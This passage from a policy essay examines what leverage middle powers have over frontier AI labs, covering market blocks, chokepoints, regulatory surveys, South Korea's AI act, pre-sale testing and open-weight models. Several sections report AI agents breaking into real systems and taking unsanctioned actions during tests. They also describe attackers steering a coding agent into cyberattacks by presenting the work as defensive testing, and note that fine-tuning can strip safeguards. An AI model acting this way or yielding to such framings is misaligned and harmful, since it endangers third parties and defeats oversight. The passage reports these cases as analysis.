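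OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after about four weeks. It had published the explanations, added an age declaration for Italian users and given Europeans a form for objecting to training. The authority had not required OpenAI to retrain its model.

OpenAI lost almost no sales during its four weeks out of the Italian market. When the Italian authority fined it 15 million euros in December 2024, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than a million euros.

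OpenAI had much more to lose in the rest of Europe. The European Union's data protection law applies in every member state and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators in other member states were already asking questions, and in April they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had refused Italy's demands, others might have ordered similar blocks. In the model, the prospect of copying by other states is only a reason not to give in, but here it was also a reason not to refuse. A small state can therefore have more leverage than its own market suggests if its neighbors share its law and seem ready to act.

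### News in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to pay publishers for the news they carried. The government estimated that this would cost Meta about C$62 million a year and Google C$172 million. In August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so it had nothing to pay for. It was still blocking news there more than two years later.

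Meta gave up very little. It said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and tracking data from the first weeks showed that Canadians used Facebook about as much as before. Paying would also have encouraged other governments, several of which were considering it, to ask for the same. The federal government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram, but it had been spending only about C$10 million a year there. Canadian publishers lost most of their audience on both platforms.

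Google, which faced the same law and also threatened to remove news, agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year. It probably had much more to lose by removing news, because people go to a search engine to look for it.

AI companies can respond to a rule as Meta did, by withdrawing only the service it covers. A lab that dislikes a national rule on medical advice can have its chatbot refuse medical questions in that country and keep its subscribers. The lab then risks only what medical answers earn there. A government may prefer refusals to bad advice, but if it wanted good advice, it will have lost the service it was trying to improve.

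### Acting together

Regulators pursued Grok separately in early 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it within a week of one another but restored access on different dates and terms, while Brazil, India and the European Union ran their own proceedings. The three Southeast Asian governments could have agreed on a single list of safeguards, tested Grok in each country and kept it blocked until it passed in all three. X would have faced a larger loss, and the governments would have shared the work of checking.

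A group of states has trouble staying together when it demands something more expensive than a filter. In the invented example, each state threatens the lab with an expected loss of $70 million, so at least eight must take part to win a delay that would cost the lab $500 million. If ten join, the lab's home government can defeat the threat by persuading three to leave. Each state has a reason to leave, because it would benefit from a safer model anyway and could escape the tariffs.

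Joint regulation might also influence investors. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht writes that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI, the labs would keep their home markets but might attract less ambitious investment. He calls this "some leverage", but presents it as something desperate governments might do and doesn't recommend it. These states would also slow AI's spread among their own businesses.

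Other proposals would pool supply-chain chokepoints. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj describes a coalition that would use Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese semiconductor equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise to bargain for access to American frontier models. Its members could try this before committing to an allied frontier model, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. guywj admits that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but points out that the same could happen to a joint model project after they had spent far more.

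Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favors small groups of countries with complementary industries. Liu points to the supply chain for chip parts that use light, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply the substrates, wafers and lasers. No member of such a group could easily coerce the others. The steady mutual dependence this plan relies on would take years to build.

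Under a plan published by Forethought, a research organization, middle powers would preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to make sure that any future superintelligent AI refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. A government could check Grok's images by giving the chatbot a few hundred prompts, but it could hardly verify this refusal the same way.

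### Do chokepoints give leverage?

The best evidence comes from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands the strongest claim of any middle power to hold a chokepoint in AI. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about a dispute between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older but still advanced machines.

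Dylan thinks the concessions the Dutch appear to have won show little real leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which American officials described as a down payment for Dutch support, but it would have done so only if it expected the rules to work against China. ASML also kept shipping for months after the two governments reached a deal in January 2023, and China's share of its sales of the disputed machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023, but the governments had agreed on that timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked the licenses soon after American officials learned how many machines were still going to China.

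Washington could also have used its foreign direct product rule at any time. The rule lets it restrict foreign goods made with American technology, on which ASML depends heavily. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, for example, makes the light source for its most advanced machines. One American official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The former officials said they had held back mainly to preserve alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

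Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the leading power can't easily replace, withholding it would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands clearly met only the first condition. In terms of the model, it could have caused an enormous loss, but American officials thought the chance that it would was close to zero.

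This is one dispute, reconstructed from officials' memories, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines. A coalition might withstand retaliation better than the Netherlands could alone. But using a chokepoint can destroy it. Liu recalls that after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers.

Threatening the chip supply would also be far too drastic for most disputes about AI products. Stopping ASML's deliveries would disrupt the whole chip industry, including Dutch suppliers, and no government would do that over a chatbot's advice to teenagers. Chokepoints are better suited to demands about access to frontier models or the pace of their development, where the stakes are high enough to justify the damage.

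### Leicht's case against regulating labs from abroad

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese labs develop AI. The European Union's AI Act is the leading attempt, and its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly. Leicht expects that whenever a rule becomes a real burden, labs will ask Washington for help and use their own economic weight to avoid it. He is unsure how much the act's transparency rules for frontier models add to what California's SB 53 already requires.

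Leicht also thinks the best time for this approach has passed. Foreign rules spread most easily when technical officials negotiate them out of public view and companies adapt before politicians notice. The European Union's data protection law benefited from this, but governments everywhere now watch AI closely. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome foreign regulation of American labs.

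Leicht says such attempts also do harm. They let American opponents portray AI safety as a foreign import, and they use up a country's limited influence in Washington on benefits that go mostly to the rest of the world. Safety advocates then lose credibility at home, where they could be helping their governments defend against AI-enabled crime or prepare for job losses. He especially criticizes a paper by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI that, by his account, proposes that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He considers the groups honest about how much pressure it would take to change AI development, but thinks no coalition would hold together behind that threat.

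Leicht instead recommends that middle powers concentrate on how AI is used. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, Leicht also advised middle powers to supply things that stay scarce as AI improves, such as advanced manufacturing.

Leicht is probably right about demands that would change how a lab trains its models. The hypothetical state with a $400 million market can't force a $500 million delay, and a coalition large enough to force one would give Washington a strong reason to break it up. He offers less evidence that such attempts backfire. "European-style" is plausibly a damaging label in American politics, but he doesn't show that it has led to the defeat of any particular law the safety movement supported.

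Leicht's argument applies less well to rules about a product. He says that a condition for entering a market becomes a rule about development when a company can't build a separate product for that market. But companies can often comply by adding a local filter or hidden instructions, as they could under Brazil's election rules. Meeting such demands costs companies little, and the demands serve the national interest that Leicht wants governments to pursue. Governments that make them still run some risk of retaliation, since the American tariffs on Brazil were partly a response to orders about social media accounts.

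Some of his advice also assumes a fairly strong state. In an online forum reply to the essay, Oladimeji says it describes places like Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which have working institutions, technical expertise and enough economic weight for the labs to notice them. A poorer country may have little advanced manufacturing to offer the United States, and its government may find it easier to join its neighbors in demanding a filter than to build an industry that American labs need.

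## Which advanced AI stays beyond national enforcement?

A threat to close a market influences only companies that sell something there, and it works best when the government can check whether they have complied. For some of the most capable AI, one or both of these conditions don't hold. A lab can use a model that it doesn't sell in the country, an attacker can run one from abroad, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without dealing with its developer. Even when a lab sells its model locally, the government usually knows only what the lab chooses to tell it.

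### Break-ins from abroad

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into another company's computers during a test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and ran them in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this distracts from human mistakes, since OpenAI had told the models to find complex paths through a computer system and had not reliably enforced any boundary.

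Schwab and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute also recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

If OpenAI's models had reached a hospital in Jakarta instead, Indonesia's usual enforcement tools would not have stopped the intrusion. The ministry could order Telkomsel to block ChatGPT, but that would only stop Indonesians from connecting to OpenAI. The intrusion would come from abroad and could look like any other foreign traffic. Delisting the app or stopping subscriptions would affect only customers who had nothing to do with the test. An Indonesian court could order OpenAI to pay damages, and that prospect might make the company more careful. But the order would come after the harm, and a lab with no business in Indonesia could ignore it.

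Attackers are even harder to reach. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organizations. The attackers got the agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by presenting it as defensive security testing. A country that had banned every Anthropic product would have been just as exposed, because the attackers had their own accounts. Anthropic could close those accounts, but a developer could not have cut off the group's access to an open-weight model running on the group's own machines.

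A state can still use its market to get information. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that the government considered the disclosure inadequate and in November announced plans for a law requiring independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies that want to do business in Australia. A new regulator would supervise these companies. The government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover or when it will start.

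Such a law could have forced OpenAI to explain the break-in properly, though it would not have prevented it. It would have no effect on a lab that sells nothing in Australia. It would also depend on the company noticing an incident and admitting it, since outsiders often can't tell which model an intruder used, or whether they used one.

To prevent attacks, a state mostly has to rely on its own defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That helps only organizations that monitor their networks, and it may not be true of newer models.

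### What twenty jurisdictions require

Most middle powers also allow companies to sell frontier models that nobody has tested for the government. The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, whose five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI or a subset such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such systems. They excluded defence and national security.

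The researchers then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found most of the provisions with an AI model's help, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. If a complete search of a country's documents found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

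The 101 retained documents contain 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The United Kingdom has 12, all in its online safety and crime laws, and none of them puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

By the study's count, ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding instrument of their own. Nine of them are France and Germany, which rely on EU law, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa, which have no binding rule on general-purpose AI. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

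Evaluation has even less legal force. Of the 136 provisions identified that call for someone to test an AI system or verify claims about it, only six are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, so a developer can test its own model and a government agency can test the system it has just bought. Thirty allow for an independent tester, in some cases only as an alternative to self-assessment.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and allows fines if they don't. But the Act lets developers do this testing themselves.

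The study contradicts itself about South Korea, because it also lists Article 30 of the country's AI law among the binding evaluation duties that apply to developers. That article mainly supports voluntary certification. Under it, companies should try to have "high-impact" AI certified before they offer it, which is much weaker than an obligation to have a model tested.

The study's categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. But this is unlikely to explain the lack of evaluation duties elsewhere, because the researchers searched specifically for them. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create such duties, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

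### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has come closest to regulating foreign developers directly. Its AI Basic Act, also called the Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers systems run from abroad if they affect users or markets in Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The strictest safety duties in South Korea's act apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10^25 operations, although its developer can argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's extra duties by default, but not under South Korea's strictest ones.

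In September 2025 the Korean government said that no model anywhere met the computing threshold, The Asia Business Daily reported. Less than a year later, Schwab and colleagues used the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The computing condition now matters in practice, though a company can still dispute the other two conditions.

A company whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science and technology ministry. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds details about risk assessment, incident management and reporting deadlines. These duties give the ministry more information than most middle powers receive, but the company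 still assesses itself and does not need the ministry's approval before selling a model.

The minister can inspect companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The maximum fine for disobeying is about $20,000, which OpenAI takes in as revenue in about 13 seconds. Failing to appoint a local representative carries the same maximum. Because of the grace period, the government will collect no fines before late January 2027.

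IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the act "largely an empty shell" that protects companies from any serious burden. The government wanted the act to both support and regulate the domestic AI industry, and heavy fines could have discouraged Korean developers. But the low maximum fine also applies to foreign labs, which have much more money and less reason to cooperate with a Korean ministry.

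Korea requires a foreign AI company to appoint a local representative if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. By August 2026, only Anthropic had appointed and registered one, according to 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished the process.

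Both companies were already discussing the act with the ministry, which may be why they saw no hurry. Some companies may also have been waiting for an amendment proposed in May that would favour a foreign company's own Korean subsidiary as its representative. Registering a representative is among the easiest things a government can ask of a foreign company. If large labs take more than six months to do it, the ministry can hardly expect them to change a model on request unless the penalty is stronger.

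### Testing as a condition of sale

A government could forbid companies to offer a frontier model locally until an approved outside tester has examined and certified it, much as many countries require tests before a company can sell a new medicine. Middle powers have the means to enforce such a rule. A regulator can check whether a model has a certificate as easily as Indonesia's ministry can check whether a service has registered. If a company sells an uncertified model, the government can order operators to block it and app stores to remove it, and tell banks and public agencies not to buy it.

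Such a law would depend on testers getting enough access. Anyone with an account can test how a public chatbot answers, but tests for dangerous abilities often require a version without the outer safeguards, which only the lab can supply. British and American government testers used versions of closed models without these safeguards for their July comparison with Kimi K3. METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organizations, examine some models before release under voluntary agreements. Schwab and colleagues report that such evaluators describe their access as inconsistent and usually get days rather than weeks. A law could make adequate access a condition of entering the market.

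The government would also need qualified staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, together with training people to run and adapt AI systems, would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions already have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but only the European AI Office can act on what its tests find. The British institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐…"韓도 위험평가 체계 갖춰야* that a state-backed security institute in South Korea recommended a national system for assessing frontier models.

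Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found specify a type of test but no passing score. Only two provisions in the sample call for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for a government that fears the model will help someone make a weapon. Without a published standard, a regulator that refuses a model would have trouble defending the decision in court or in trade talks with Washington.

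Testing also takes time. If a lab releases a new version every nine weeks and the tests take six, local businesses will be a version behind two-thirds of the time. Some labs might skip a small country altogether. Many governments already worry about losing access to the best models, so they will hesitate to add delays of their own. South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned in August that American export controls on frontier models could return at any time (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

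Several countries could reduce the cost and delay by accepting the same test. A lab that passed in the UK could then sell in Australia, South Korea and Brazil without repeating it, and the combined market would give the lab a much better reason to cooperate. The country with the best testers would probably choose the methods, and those methods might miss problems in other languages. Each country could add a short local test for these problems.

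Letting an outsider test a finished model is among the more realistic demands a middle power could make of a frontier lab, because it costs the lab far less than retraining the model and labs already do it voluntarily for some testers. Australia's plan for independent evaluations could become the first real trial of this demand if the final law requires companies to pass the evaluations before selling their models. But a condition of sale would not have applied to the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face, because the company was using the models internally.

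### How close open models are to closed ones

A condition of sale also works poorly for a model that people can download for free. One such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked fourth in the world on an index of overall ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

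The table compares Kimi K3's score with the best score among the closed models listed in *Kimi K3*, the document Moonshot AI published with the model.

| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| Difficult questions from many fields, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 73.0 |
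| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 90.4 |

On a test of professional office work, Kimi K3 was rated 61 points below Anthropic's Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, Kimi K3 would win about 41 percent of direct comparisons with Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback on some tasks, which may have lowered its scores. The British and American tests showed a much wider gap in offensive cyber work.

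Developers of both open and closed models have released newer versions since July, but in December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. A government that regulates only closed models can therefore expect open models with similar abilities to become available for download fairly soon.

### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot publishes most of Kimi K3's parameters in a compact format that uses 4 bits, or half a byte, for each one. The memory needed just to hold the model is therefore:

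**2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes**

Nvidia's H200, a common chip for running large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The model would need more than ten of them. Ten hold just over 1,400 gigabytes, but the model also needs working memory for each conversation, and the compact format stores some extra numbers for scaling. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so an organization would need at least two servers.

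Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to generate each word or piece of a word. It consists largely of 896 separate blocks, called experts, and selects 16 of them at each step. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, since the next step may need different experts.

Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which have more memory than older chips, as compatible with Kimi K3. Eight B300s have more than two terabytes of memory, enough for the model and some conversations. Serving many people at once takes much more equipment. According to Northflank, which sells hosting, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use and has published no minimum.

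A single suitable server costs several hundred thousand dollars. A bank, telecom operator, large university or government agency in almost any middle power could afford one, and a local cloud company could buy enough to serve the public. Most small businesses and individuals could not afford one, but they can rent sixteen chips for $64 an hour if each chip costs $4 an hour. Someone willing to wait longer for answers can also keep most of the model's parameters in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper. Many smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

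### Levers over open-weight models

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own computers, for $3 per million units of input text and $15 per million units of output, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A government can block that service or stop payments to it, as with any foreign chatbot. Doing so would not affect copies running elsewhere, just as DeepSeek's suspension in South Korea left Korean organizations free to run its models.

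The government could also try to stop downloads. A few large sites, such as Hugging Face, distribute most open-weight models, and a government could ask them to withhold a model from local users or order network operators to block the sites. But a single download could supply a whole country, because the recipient can copy the files to anyone. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes takes a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. Blocking all of Hugging Face would also deprive local researchers of many harmless models.

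The United States might eventually restrict these models too. After reports in July that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies argued against restricting publication. It proposed stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary country still controls or operates, but not for public copies that an American organization runs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to policymakers that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A middle power could adopt the same distinction if it mainly worries about where its citizens' data goes, but this would not help much if it objects to what the model can do.

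Domestic cloud companies are easier to regulate than download sites because they have local licenses, staff and equipment. A government can order them to remove Kimi K3 from their catalogues, which would deter businesses that want a ready-made service. A customer who rents bare chips can still load the model, and the cloud company can't detect this without examining the customer's code or data.

Rules that apply only to large customers won't cover this use either. The American limit on remote access is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, come to only 2 percent of that. A government could set a lower limit in its own reporting rules, but it would then collect reports on thousands of ordinary businesses, and customers could still rent chips abroad.

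Deployers are the best remaining target when the government knows who they are. It can require a hospital or public agency to test its copy of Kimi K3, filter the answers and keep records, and financial supervisors can ask the same of banks. Open weights make some of this easier because a regulator can download the model and run any test without the developer's permission, and the version it approves changes only if the deployer changes it. With a closed model, the regulator has to negotiate access and test again whenever the lab updates the service.

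People who want to avoid supervision can also remove the model's safeguards with modest further training, so testing the published version reveals little about how an attacker's copy will behave. An attacker might not need to retrain Kimi K3, because its original safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the British and American tests.
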